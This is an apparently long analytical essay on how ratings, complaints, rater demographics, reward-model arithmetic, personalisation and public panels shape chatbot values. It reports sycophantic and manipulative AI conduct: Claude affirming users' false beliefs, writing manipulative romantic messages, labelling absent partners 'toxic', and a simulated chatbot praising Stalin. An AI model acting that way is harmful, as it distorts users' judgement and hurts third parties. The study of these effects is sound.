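Complaints have the same selection problem as ratings, but they contain more information. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) studied 137,154 posts from the Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between December 2022 and November 2025. The posts came from 89,346 people, the great majority of whom posted only once, so a few users did not dominate the forum. But Reddit's users are younger, whiter, more often male and more educated than the general population.

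People post what they think is worth posting, which is different from what they do most. Posts about programming became less common over the three years, probably because programming with ChatGPT had stopped being remarkable or because programmers had moved to other forums. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025, and those about attachment or companionship peaked at 3.8% in April 2025. Both began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

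Dai and colleagues tested whether anyone could have spotted this at the time. Their method learns the main topics from past posts and checks each day whether a chosen topic has become more than 5% more common than before. It is designed to keep the total risk of a false alarm at 10%, however long the monitoring runs. For therapy, it would have raised an alarm on 29 October 2024, almost six months before the update that OpenAI withdrew.

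The researchers benefited from hindsight, since they chose to track the topic of therapy after they knew how things had turned out. When they used topics learned from ChatGPT's first few months, they got no alarm, because those topics described the later posts too poorly. OpenAI also had some awareness of the issue and had listed emotional reliance as a possible concern in August 2024. Still, the information was public and free, and it came from people describing their own lives, which is a strong argument for reading what users volunteer.

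Complaints can show how strongly a change affected some users, but they are a poor measure of how many users share that reaction. In the week after OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, 1,332 posts on one forum complained about the new model, the loss of the old one or missing conversations. At least 406 of them (30.5%) involved emotional engagement with ChatGPT, although OpenAI had found that less than 2% of messages did. Dai and colleagues take the difference as evidence of how much these users were affected, which seems right. But a company that counted the complaints as votes would have given these users about 16 times the weight of their share of messages. Their share of all users may be closer to their share of complaints, because someone who relies on ChatGPT for comfort may also send it many messages about other things.

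*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) classified 18 months of Reddit posts about harm from AI and put 45% of them under frustration and dissatisfaction, many of them routine complaints about usability. Inaccurate or invented content accounted for 16% and psychological distress for 14%. In *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026), Reddit users described delusion, addiction and a chatbot that blamed them for its own limitations. Users who choose to post also disagree with one another. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, about 10% of the discussions were positive about sycophancy or similar behaviour, including one from a mental health professional who defended ChatGPT's affirming style.

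### What a quick reaction leaves out

Even if every user rated every answer, the ratings would still record only how people felt at that moment. Sharma and colleagues found that, among rated Claude conversations, those that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which the user seemed to have already adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed.

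The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average when users had already acted on Claude's words or adopted its moral judgements. Many of them said in the conversation that they regretted it. Some had sent a romantic interest or a relative a message that Claude had written, and came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. The ratings are low partly because the researchers used regret as one of the signs for identifying these cases. But the comparison does show a limit of ratings, since a user who feels regret only a week after closing the chat leaves the original thumbs-up in the data.

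In Anthropic's interviews, some people looked back critically on conversations with Claude that they might well have given a thumbs-up at the time. One person in South Korea, during a difficult period with a friend, talked to Claude instead of to the friend and lost the friendship. The interviewee called it "a stupid choice". An American said that Claude had reinforced a mistaken view of problems in the family and should have been more critical.

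A company can reduce this bias without getting rid of it. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts, then picked the answer to each prompt that the reward model scored highest. Picking answers this way hardly changed how often they took over the user's judgement. Unlike the raters, who appeared to prefer such answers, the reward model didn't favour them, but it did little to discourage them.

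Asking users for feedback later would let them report regret, but it would not show what happened to people outside the conversation, such as the landlord's tenant in the first section. In some of the Claude conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for users to send word for word, told them when to send them, and suggested tactics for manipulating the recipient. In others, Claude called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side, and the user ended the relationship. A misleading fundraising email can reach 500 people, but only the person who asked Claude for it can rate it.

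Children are in a similar position. A tired parent who asks whether a child's fever can wait until Monday may rate a reassuring answer highly. If the answer is wrong, the child bears most of the risk, and a small child can't rate the answer or explain later what went wrong.

A better complaints system would reach only some of these people. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting people who interact with an AI system report problems, and having evaluators combine the reports to find patterns. But the recipient of the romantic message has never interacted with the system, and may not know that an AI wrote it.

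The main advantage of representative surveys over ratings is that they include people like this recipient. But respondents can tick three hopes on a list of 17 as hastily as users press a heart button. To find out what people think after hearing the arguments, a company would have to give a recruited panel time and information, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to do.

### The case for listening to users

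Defenders of user feedback can reasonably argue that users know a product's effects better than anyone, and that their behavior is less hypothetical than answers to a pollster. In the American survey, 56% of people worried about becoming dependent on AI, but only about a fifth of them said they would feel significant disruption if it vanished tomorrow. Among people who weren't worried, about a third said they would. Worry was therefore more common among people who expected less disruption, and a company that relied on the survey alone might look for dependence among the wrong people.

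The interviews suggest that users' knowledge is most valuable on problems they have experienced themselves. Of the people who said that unreliable answers got in the way of good decisions, 79% had experienced this. Lawyers were particularly likely to have done so, and a survey of people who have never used a chatbot could not replace what they know. But most of those who discussed AI taking people's jobs or income were describing something they expected and had not seen. Claude users have little more direct evidence on that subject than anyone else, and may have a reason to be optimistic.

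Behaviour is also less informative than it looks, because a person who keeps using a chatbot at work may love it or may have a manager who insists on it. Those who remain users are also the people for whom the product worked well enough. 81% of the interviewees said that AI had taken a step towards what they wanted, but that figure left out anyone who had tried Claude, found it useless or upsetting, and closed the account. Those people also know its effects, and a company that wants to hear from them has to seek them out.

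## Training on the ratings of different groups

Recruiting raters who resemble the public costs more than collecting feedback from whichever users choose to give it. Fairness is one reason to do it, but the expense is easier to justify if the choice of raters also changes the resulting model. Experiments suggest that it does, although the differences are fairly small. How a developer uses the ratings can matter more than who gave them.

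### The same answers, rated by different people

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They recruited 1,095 paid participants in the United States and Germany through the website Prolific. Each participant rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point scale, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

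The prompts concerned gender, and many were hostile. One was a question about why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid. An uncensored model wrote the answers, and was sometimes told to reply as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy, so raters saw a wide range of responses.

About three people rated each answer, and their scores on any one quality differed about 85% of the time. Some of this disagreement was related to the raters' gender, politics, race and age. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotyped than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. People in their fifties rated them 41% less helpful than the youngest participants did.

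These percentages probably make the differences sound larger than they are. They come from a type of regression that normally measures the odds of giving a higher rating. If the percentages refer to odds, then where 50% of women put an answer above some point on the toxicity scale, about 45% of comparable men would. Where 50% of white participants put an answer above some point for emotional awareness, about 59% of Black participants would. People within each group also disagreed a lot. On a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on toxicity within the groups that Ali and colleagues compared ranged from 0.33 to 0.44.

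*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) found similar differences in ratings of AI-generated images. In the study, 637 people rated how harmful they found 1,000 images. The probability that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For Black and white raters the figure was 0.57, and for the youngest and oldest raters it was barely above 0.5. Combinations of traits were sometimes more informative. For example, Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with one another 1.39 times as much as they agreed with everyone else. Knowing someone's group therefore helps only a little in predicting their ratings.

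### Models trained on each group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then used the ratings to train seven open models of 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They compared the effects of training on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants, with the same number of ratings from each side of a comparison. They trained the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Jin and colleagues had used on typed corrections. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers.

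Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models trained on white and Black participants' ratings was also about 5 points. Training on women's ratings made answers about 3.5 points less toxic than training on men's. Each effect was limited to the quality the raters had judged. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings did not noticeably change emotional awareness.

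One plausible explanation is that training on stricter ratings changes a model more. Conservative and Black participants were more likely to rate the existing answers as emotionally aware, so training on their ratings would have put less pressure on a model to change those answers.

A higher score in this experiment means only that GPT-4o-mini preferred the answers. Its judgments matched those of human experts 85% of the time, which is fairly good, but nobody asked Black or conservative participants to judge the models trained on their own ratings. These participants may have a different idea of emotional awareness, and those models may fit it better. So although the experiment is good evidence that changing the raters changes the model, it is poor evidence about which raters produce a better one.

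### Scales, disagreement and training methods

Several technical choices had larger effects than the choice of raters. The table shows how much more each choice reduced toxicity than its alternative.

| Choice | Extra reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 3.5 points |
| A five-point scale instead of a two-point one | 4.4 points |
| Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote | 8.4 points |
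| DPO instead of GRPO | 13.9 points |

The two-point scale resembles thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Ali and colleagues created it by simplifying the five-point ratings and dropping the neutral ones, so part of the loss may come from having less data. Even so, the result suggests that companies lose useful information when they let users answer only yes or no.

Keeping every rating when raters disagreed about an answer reduced toxicity by 24.2 points compared with an untrained model. Averaging the ratings reduced it by 22.9 points, and taking a majority vote reduced it by 15.8. Using only the answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by 3.9 points, probably because that left very little data.

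The amount of data probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because averaging did much better than majority voting even though both leave one rating per answer. Suppose two people give an answer the lowest toxicity rating, 1, and a third gives it 5. A majority vote records a 1, while the average rounds to 2. Averaging preserves some of the third person's objection, and such objections seem to have carried real information about toxicity.

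Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive methods make models safer. That seems right for toxicity as measured by GPT-4o-mini, but it doesn't show that people in the minority got a model they liked, because keeping everyone's ratings in the data still produces a single model with a single way of behaving.

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, has the model write several answers to each prompt and learn from how each one scores relative to the others. It did much worse than DPO here, but a company with far more data might get a different result. In the same comparison, using DPO to train for both low toxicity and emotional awareness reduced toxicity by 15.9 points, compared with 24.3 when low toxicity was the only goal. Adding a second goal weakened the effect on the first, much as adding hearts did at Meta.

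### Whose opinions reward models favour

Many developers don't collect ratings but use a reward model that somebody else has trained, so they inherit whatever preferences it learned. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open reward models score every possible answer to multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. Yang then converted the scores into percentages and compared them with how 60 groups of Americans had answered.

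How closely a reward model matched people depended mainly on the model. On a second set of questions, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models, where 1 is perfect. But the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models most closely matched people in the American South with less formal education, and were a worse match for people at the political extremes and some religious groups.

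The method may cause part of this pattern. A reward model that hardly distinguishes between the answers gives them all similar percentages, so it resembles a divided group more than a united one. If people with strong ideologies mostly agree among themselves, they would look poorly represented even if the model were not biased against their views.

Yang also told the reward models to judge as a member of a particular group would. This changed little, and most models matched the group better without the instruction. Some models preferred stereotyped statements to their opposites, though the pattern varied by model. Yang gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024 and tested no commercial reward models, so the specific rankings may be out of date. The prompting result is more useful than the rankings because it suggests that a developer can't easily correct a reward model's leanings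 after training.

### How 60% becomes 98%

Differences between groups look small in these studies, but training can magnify them. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap that fits this is

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

If the starting model gives both answers equally often and the penalty strength β is 0.1, ideal training makes the odds of A

e^(0.405 / 0.1) ≈ 58 to 1

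so the model gives A about 98% of the time. Four raters in ten preferred B, and users will almost never see it.

The same arithmetic shows when it matters who rates:

| Raters who prefer A | How often the trained model gives A |
|---|---|
| 48% | 31% |
| 52% | 69% |
| 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 98% |

If replacing one group of raters with another moves support for A from 52% to 48%, the model switches from usually giving A to usually giving B. If it moves support from 90% to 80%, the model gives A almost every time in either case. Modest differences between groups therefore matter most on questions that divide people nearly evenly. (Real training stops short of this ideal, so the switch would be less sharp.)

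With β at 1, as in the first section's example, the model would match the raters' 60 to 40 split. That would be sensible for choosing between two styles of poem, but not for answering a medical question, where the 40% may be wrong.

### How a third answer changes the winner

With more than two answers, a reward model can favour one that most people like less than another. Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. The raters compare each pair equally often. The table shows how often the answer in each row wins.

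| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to B. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.53 above A, so with β at 0.1 the trained model would give B about 200 times for every A. C is nobody's favourite, and removing it from the comparisons doesn't change anyone's preference between A and B. Yet A then gets the highest score, and the model would give A 88% of the time.

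Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard method works this way in general. Their theorem covers any case where ratings depend on "hidden context", meaning information the reward model isn't given, such as who the rater is. The reward model then ranks answers by their average win rate, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs of answers chosen at random. In practice, developers choose which answers people compare, and the example shows that their choice can determine which answer wins.

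The Borda count is defensible because everyone in the example ranks B first or second, while 45% rank A last, so B is arguably the better compromise. But few developers choose the rule on purpose, and one of its known weaknesses is that it can reward dishonesty. If the 55% pretended to rank the answers A, C, B, then B's average would fall to 45%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win with 55%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport what they like. An organised group of users could do this with thumbs-down buttons, though most people who rate answers probably don't think so strategically.

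Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that uses customers' feedback to train a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly improves the advice for most users but seriously harms those who can't afford college without the grant.

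If raters could state how much each answer was worth to them, the answer about the grant might score higher on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always work out that average from comparisons alone. They also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings favours whoever has the most extreme preferences.

They propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one. A wide range suggests that people disagreed or were following different instructions. They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons were about which answer was more helpful and half about which was less harmful. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only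 from 68% to 66%. This rule gives great weight to whoever dislikes an answer most, which makes sense for dangerous instructions but would favor bland answers to requests for poetry.

### A dataset that records who the raters are

Testing ideas like these on real people requires knowing who gave each rating, which most public datasets don't record. The main exception is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who described themselves and how they thought an AI should behave. Each person then had about six conversations with language models. A third of the conversations could be about anything, a third were about something the person valued, and a third were about something controversial where they lived.

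In each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies. It includes samples of about 300 people each from the United States and Britain, chosen to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. All participants spoke English, and as a group they were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

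Kirk and colleagues used the American sample to simulate letting different groups choose a model. They drew a random group, let it pick its favourite model, and measured how well that model would suit everyone else. Groups of 10 chose less suitable models than groups of 100, and all-male groups tended to choose models that suited other people less well.

Groups of 100 white participants made choices that suited the American sample as a whole slightly better than the choices of representative groups did, but suited non-white participants worse. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have considered the all-white groups an improvement.

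No choice of panel could have satisfied everyone. Even the most popular model was people's favourite only 45% of the time when they compared it with a few others.

### Choosing raters by lottery

Organisers of citizens' assemblies often choose members by sortition, a random draw under quotas that make the group resemble the population. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied this method to the PRISM raters in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They set quotas for a panel of 145 people to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. An algorithm designed a lottery over all the panels that met the quotas, so that the person least likely to be selected had as high a chance as possible.

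The researchers used the lottery in two ways. For the "hard panel", they drew 145 people once and trained a model only on those people's ratings. The "soft panel" kept all 1,394 raters but weighted each by their chance of selection, so that people from scarce groups counted for more. In both, a rater's influence no longer depended on how many comparisons they had supplied. The researchers proved that the soft panel's training objective equals the average objective across all possible hard panels.

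They trained Llama models of three sizes with DPO and tested them against 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had helped to write in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and judged which model's answer fitted the principle best. With the largest, 8-billion-parameter model, training on the hard panel beat training on all the raters with equal weight in 61.8% of comparisons, and beat training on PRISM's own representative American sample in 57.6%. Training on the soft panel beat training on all the raters with equal weight in 52.0%.

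Better representation is unlikely to explain most of the gap between the hard panel's 61.8% and the soft panel's 52.0%, because both panels are meant to represent the same mixture of people. Sana and colleagues trained on only one hard panel, which may have been a lucky draw. That model also made about 20 passes over its much smaller dataset, compared with two for the models trained on all the raters. When the researchers shortened the hard panel's training to check whether this mattered, the order of the models stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly. The soft panel gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of representation, and its result of 52 to 48 is a small gain. Some of that gain may come from giving equal weight to each rater instead of each comparison.

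The panel was also less American than its quotas imply. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, because the researchers filled the quotas from the whole PRISM pool. A Kenyan could fill the same place as an American of the same age, gender, religion and education, although the two may disagree about a great deal.

Sana and colleagues acknowledge that quotas are "imperfect proxies for values". Their quotas also treat each trait separately, so a panel can have the right number of young people and the right number of Black people but too few young Black people, who stood out in the study of images. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, found a similar weakness in models steered to answer as a particular group. The models could move towards the group's answers on single survey questions, but they failed to reproduce which opinions tend to go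 together in real populations. A panel of real people at least avoids that problem, because each member brings a whole set of opinions.

### Personalisation

Every method described so far produces one model for everyone. The alternative is to give each user what they prefer instead of looking for a compromise. Jin and colleagues did this with written personas, but they used another model to evaluate most of their results.

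In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested personalisation on the people it was meant for. In September 2025 they brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries, 92% of whom agreed that the description of a good AI they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences.

The researchers compared four versions of Llama. The first was the standard model, and the second received a description of the user in its prompt. The third was trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings together. The fourth used the same ratings but also learned a short code for each person, a set of numbers placed before that person's messages. The codes were mixtures of shared components, so what the model learned from one person's ratings could also apply to people with similar tastes. Participants talked to all four without knowing which was which, then rated them out of 100.

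| | Favourite after one reply | Rating compared with the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 22.0% | – |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Trained with a code for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |

Training on a varied group of people gave most of the benefit, and tailoring the model to each person added only about 1.5 points. People who disagree about abortion or religion apparently still like many of the same things in an answer. Tailoring might help more with more data, since PRISM has only about 40 comparisons per person. The model trained on everyone may also have been partly personalized already, if participants returned to subjects they had discussed before.

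The version with a description in its prompt did worse than no personalisation, largely because its replies were shorter. The researchers used small models and simple prompts, so this result is weak evidence about the memory features in ChatGPT or Claude.

Both trained models also became more sycophantic, by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and more inclined to act like a friend, by 0.6 points. Participants gave higher ratings to replies with more of either trait, even after the researchers controlled for length. More reassuringly, the strongest influence on ratings was how specific a reply was to the participant's situation.

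Personalisation can also lead a model to single out vulnerable users, as it did in the experiments with simulated users. PRISM-X did not test for this, and measuring average sycophancy would not reveal it.

How a company learns about its users may affect how acceptable they find personalisation. Personalisation based on participants' stated preferences or past ratings scored 74 out of 100 for acceptability, while methods that inferred things from their chat history, demographics or psychology scored 53. Someone who has asked for blunt answers knows why the chatbot is blunt and can change the setting, but someone the system has classed as dependent without telling them can't know why it treats them as it does or correct it.

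Companies also can't rely on simulated users to check whether personalisation works. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, its overall ranking of the four models matched the participants' ranking, but it picked the individual's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it read the participant's real conversations instead, it still picked the favourite only 40% of the time, and it put the top two models in the wrong order overall.

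### Questions that need one shared answer

For many disagreements, personalisation is clearly better than a vote. A chatbot that knows students' family incomes can explain the Pell Grant to those who need it and leave it out for others. Nobody loses if one user gets long, formal answers and another gets short, cheerful ones.

Facts are different, because whether two medicines are safe together doesn't depend on what the user believes. Most people seem to accept this. When Kirk and colleagues asked the original PRISM participants to rate what mattered in an AI, factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, and those ratings varied widely. A shared rule that the chatbot should tell the truth would therefore have much more support than any shared set of values.

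Political questions fall in between. Some PRISM participants wanted a model that would argue with them, and others wanted a neutral one. A company could reasonably offer both. Letting the chatbot guess each user's politics and agree with them is harder to defend, since a chatbot that did this in a simulation ended up praising Stalin. Whether chatbots may do this at all should be decided by one rule for all users.

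Kirk and colleagues also warn that people's preferences can work against their own interests. A chatbot therefore needs limits on what it learns from a user who wants encouragement to gamble, for example, and it needs them before it has enough information about the user to recognise the problem. It also needs a starting point for new users. For them, the personalised model in PRISM-X used a generic code learned from everyone, so it still had a common default.

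Harm to third parties is the clearest case for rules that users can't change. A landlord who wants a letter to frighten a tenant would switch off any rule against writing it. The rule protects the tenant only if the landlord can't change it, so the company has to set it for everyone. The company can't find out what the rule should be by asking each user what they prefer.

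## Asking a panel of the public: Anthropic's and OpenAI's trials

A company that needs a rule for everyone, such as one against frightening tenants, can have its staff write it or ask people recruited to represent the public. Anthropic consulted the public in 2023 and OpenAI did so in 2025, each with about 1,000 people. Anthropic's participants voted on general rules for a chatbot, while OpenAI's ranked possible answers to difficult prompts. Both tasks took more thought than pressing a thumbs-up button, but neither company had participants question experts or debate each other, as members of a citizens' assembly do.

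### How Anthropic's panel proposed rules

Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that had been testing ways for the public to influence AI. Anthropic already trained its models on a written constitution, which CIP saw as an opportunity because a panel could change the models' behaviour by changing the text.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two organisations used a survey company to recruit 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the country's population on age, gender, income and region. They couldn't balance the sample by race with the company's tools. They also turned away people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

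The researchers assumed that the filter would do little harm, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But 42% had not, and one of the main reasons for having a panel is to include people who don't use the product.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reports that the invitation to participants was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, a website where people vote agree, disagree or pass on one another's short statements, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements as examples of suitable ones, and seven of these drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. One was that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and another was that it should protect free speech even when the content might be harmful or offensive.

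Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, offensive, irrelevant or too badly worded to understand, which left 275. They reworded some statements instead of removing them. For example, they expanded "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about how the AI should treat users. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. Some models can now send messages and use websites, so a panel today could reasonably vote on that statement.

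### How votes became principles

Counting votes would have let a large group outvote a small one every time. Huang and colleagues instead used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers estimated the chance that a random member of each group would agree with it, and multiplied the two:

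consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

The result lies between 0 and 1, and a statement needed about 0.723 to get into the constitution. If both groups agreed with a statement at the same rate, about 85% of each group had to agree. The table shows invented cases, with 700 people in group A and 300 in group B.

| Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Agreement overall | Consensus | Included |
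|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 86% | 85% | 0.73 | Yes |
| 98% | 75% | 91% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 98% | 60% | 87% | 0.59 | No |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 | No |

The third statement is more popular overall than the first, but fails because the smaller group is divided over it. This scoring method protects minorities better than the averaging in reward models, provided that the minority votes distinctively enough for the software to recognise it as a group. The cut-off is also harder to reach with more groups. If there were three groups instead of two, a statement that 85% of each group supported would score only 0.61 and fail.

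The researchers took the most widely accepted statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. They chose this cut-off to make the two documents comparable and to reduce the risk that training would fail, not because of any view about how popular a rule ought to be.

The panel had the least influence on the questions its members disagreed about most, because this process keeps rules that few people object to and tends to leave out contested questions. When a user raises one of those questions, the model still has to reply, and its reply depends on the remaining principles and on the rest of its training, which the company designed.

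### What the public constitution changed

The researchers turned the chosen statements into instructions for a model that compared answers and supplied the reward signal. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, then compared them.

The public model was less biased than the other model in all nine social dimensions of BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes. A typical question describes an old man and a young man and asks which struggles with technology, without giving enough information to tell. The two models did about equally well on general knowledge, school maths, and tests of helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, the public model tended to reframe the question in a positive way, while the other tended to refuse to answer.

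These results are good evidence that ordinary people's rules need not make a model worse, but much weaker evidence that the model reflected the public's values. The researchers had no direct measure of how well its behaviour matched what participants wanted. Anthropic's staff also wanted low bias, and could perhaps have achieved the same improvement by writing more rules about fairness themselves.

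A model may also fail to follow the principles it was trained on. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published rules, using language models as judges, sometimes including the model being tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's Model Spec, with lower scores on some important rules, including the one on political manipulation. Newer models may do better, but even if a panel gets the rules changed, the model's behaviour may not change to match.

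The researchers made most of the decisions around the vote, including the population, the filter, the first statements, what to remove, how to measure consensus and the cutoff for including a statement. They were open about this, and published the votes and the code so that others could try different choices. Within those limits, participants' votes determined which statements went in, and nobody at Anthropic removed a popular statement because it was inconvenient. Anthropic could allow this more easily because the result was a research model.

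### Whether the panel influenced Anthropic's 2026 constitution

Anthropic did not replace Claude's constitution with the public one, but it took at least one idea from the project. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research.

There is no clear evidence that the panel influenced the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026. That document explains at length how Anthropic wants Claude to think and behave, rather than listing short rules that people could vote on one at a time. Anthropic said it had asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for comments, but it did not describe a public vote. The constitution probably shares some of the panel's ideas, because nearly everyone wants a chatbot to be honest and fair, but ideas that common need not have come from the panel.

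Anthropic has continued to ask people about AI through surveys and interviews. The answers may well influence its staff, but no rule determines their effect on the text of its constitution, whereas in 2023 the consensus score did.

### How OpenAI compared people's rankings with its own rules

OpenAI started from its existing Model Spec and looked for places where people disagreed with it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published on 27 August, reports on about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. The other 18 countries averaged about 37 people each, too few to show what people in Kenya or Japan think. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

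Participants each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts instead of reading the Model Spec, which is long. OpenAI had generated the prompts on subjects where people might disagree about the right behaviour. Each prompt came with four possible answers. Three were meant to represent different realistic views of how a chatbot should respond, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants ranked the four and explained their ranking. They also rated some criteria for a good answer and could write their own, which let them ask for something none of the four answers offered.

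OpenAI then built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model instructed to rank the same four answers according to the Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, people agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. If that figure counts pairs of answers, as is usual when comparing rankings, a random ranking would score 50%. Four answers make six pairs, so the average participant would have agreed with the ranker on about five of them.

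Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. It was lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI concluded that people largely agree with the Spec, but the 80% is only indirect evidence of this. As OpenAI acknowledges, the ranker had been trained on data about human preferences before it was given the Spec, so it may partly have been predicting what people like. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec. If it agreed with people nearly as often, the rules would explain little of the agreement.

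The ranker also had to interpret vague rules. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which readers could apply in quite different ways. The average also depends on the mixture of prompts, since more prompts about uncertainty would probably have raised it and more about erotica would have lowered it.

### Two routes from rankings to rules

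A ranking shows which of four answers someone preferred, but it doesn't give a rule. OpenAI tried two ways of turning rankings into rules, both focused on where participants disagreed most with the ranker.

In the automated method, a reasoning model used the disagreements and participants' explanations to generate proposed changes to the Spec. The ranker then ranked the answers again under the changed text, and OpenAI kept the proposals that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. Two versions of the method, one that processed large batches of conversations and one that processed a single conversation at a time, produced much the same proposals.

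This resembles training on a reward model and has a similar weakness. The process selects wording that changes one ranker's rankings, and a person or another model might respond to it differently. OpenAI says the results can change if the ranker uses a different model.

In the second method, a researcher read the participants' responses and proposed changes. A reasoning model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or did not address it. From one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the chatbot to recognise indirect hints of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. The rule is sensible, but a researcher who already cares about suicide prevention is more likely to infer it. Reading every response by hand would also be impractical with many more participants.

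OpenAI did not show participants the proposed rules and ask whether it had understood their views correctly, which it lists among the study's limitations. This is a pity because 685 of them later took part in a follow-up study, so OpenAI could evidently have reached many of them.

### One proposal from start to finish

The rule on political persuasion shows how much influence participants' preferences could have. The trial's prompts covered a principle in the February 2025 Spec against helping with targeted manipulation of political views. The same part of the Spec allowed "general persuasive political content".

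In an invented example, a user asks for a speech supporting a named candidate for mayor. One answer writes the speech, another gives arguments for and against the candidate, and a third refuses. The speech is allowed if "general" means that it must be for a general audience, but not if the word means that the content must be about politics in general. If participants rank the speech first and the ranker puts it third, this counts as a disagreement.

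OpenAI reviewed the gaps on political content and adopted a clarification. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the announcement, gives the old and new wording. The new rule clearly permits the mayor's speech. It allows political content for an unspecified or broad audience, regardless of the politician, party or campaign, as long as the content does not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.

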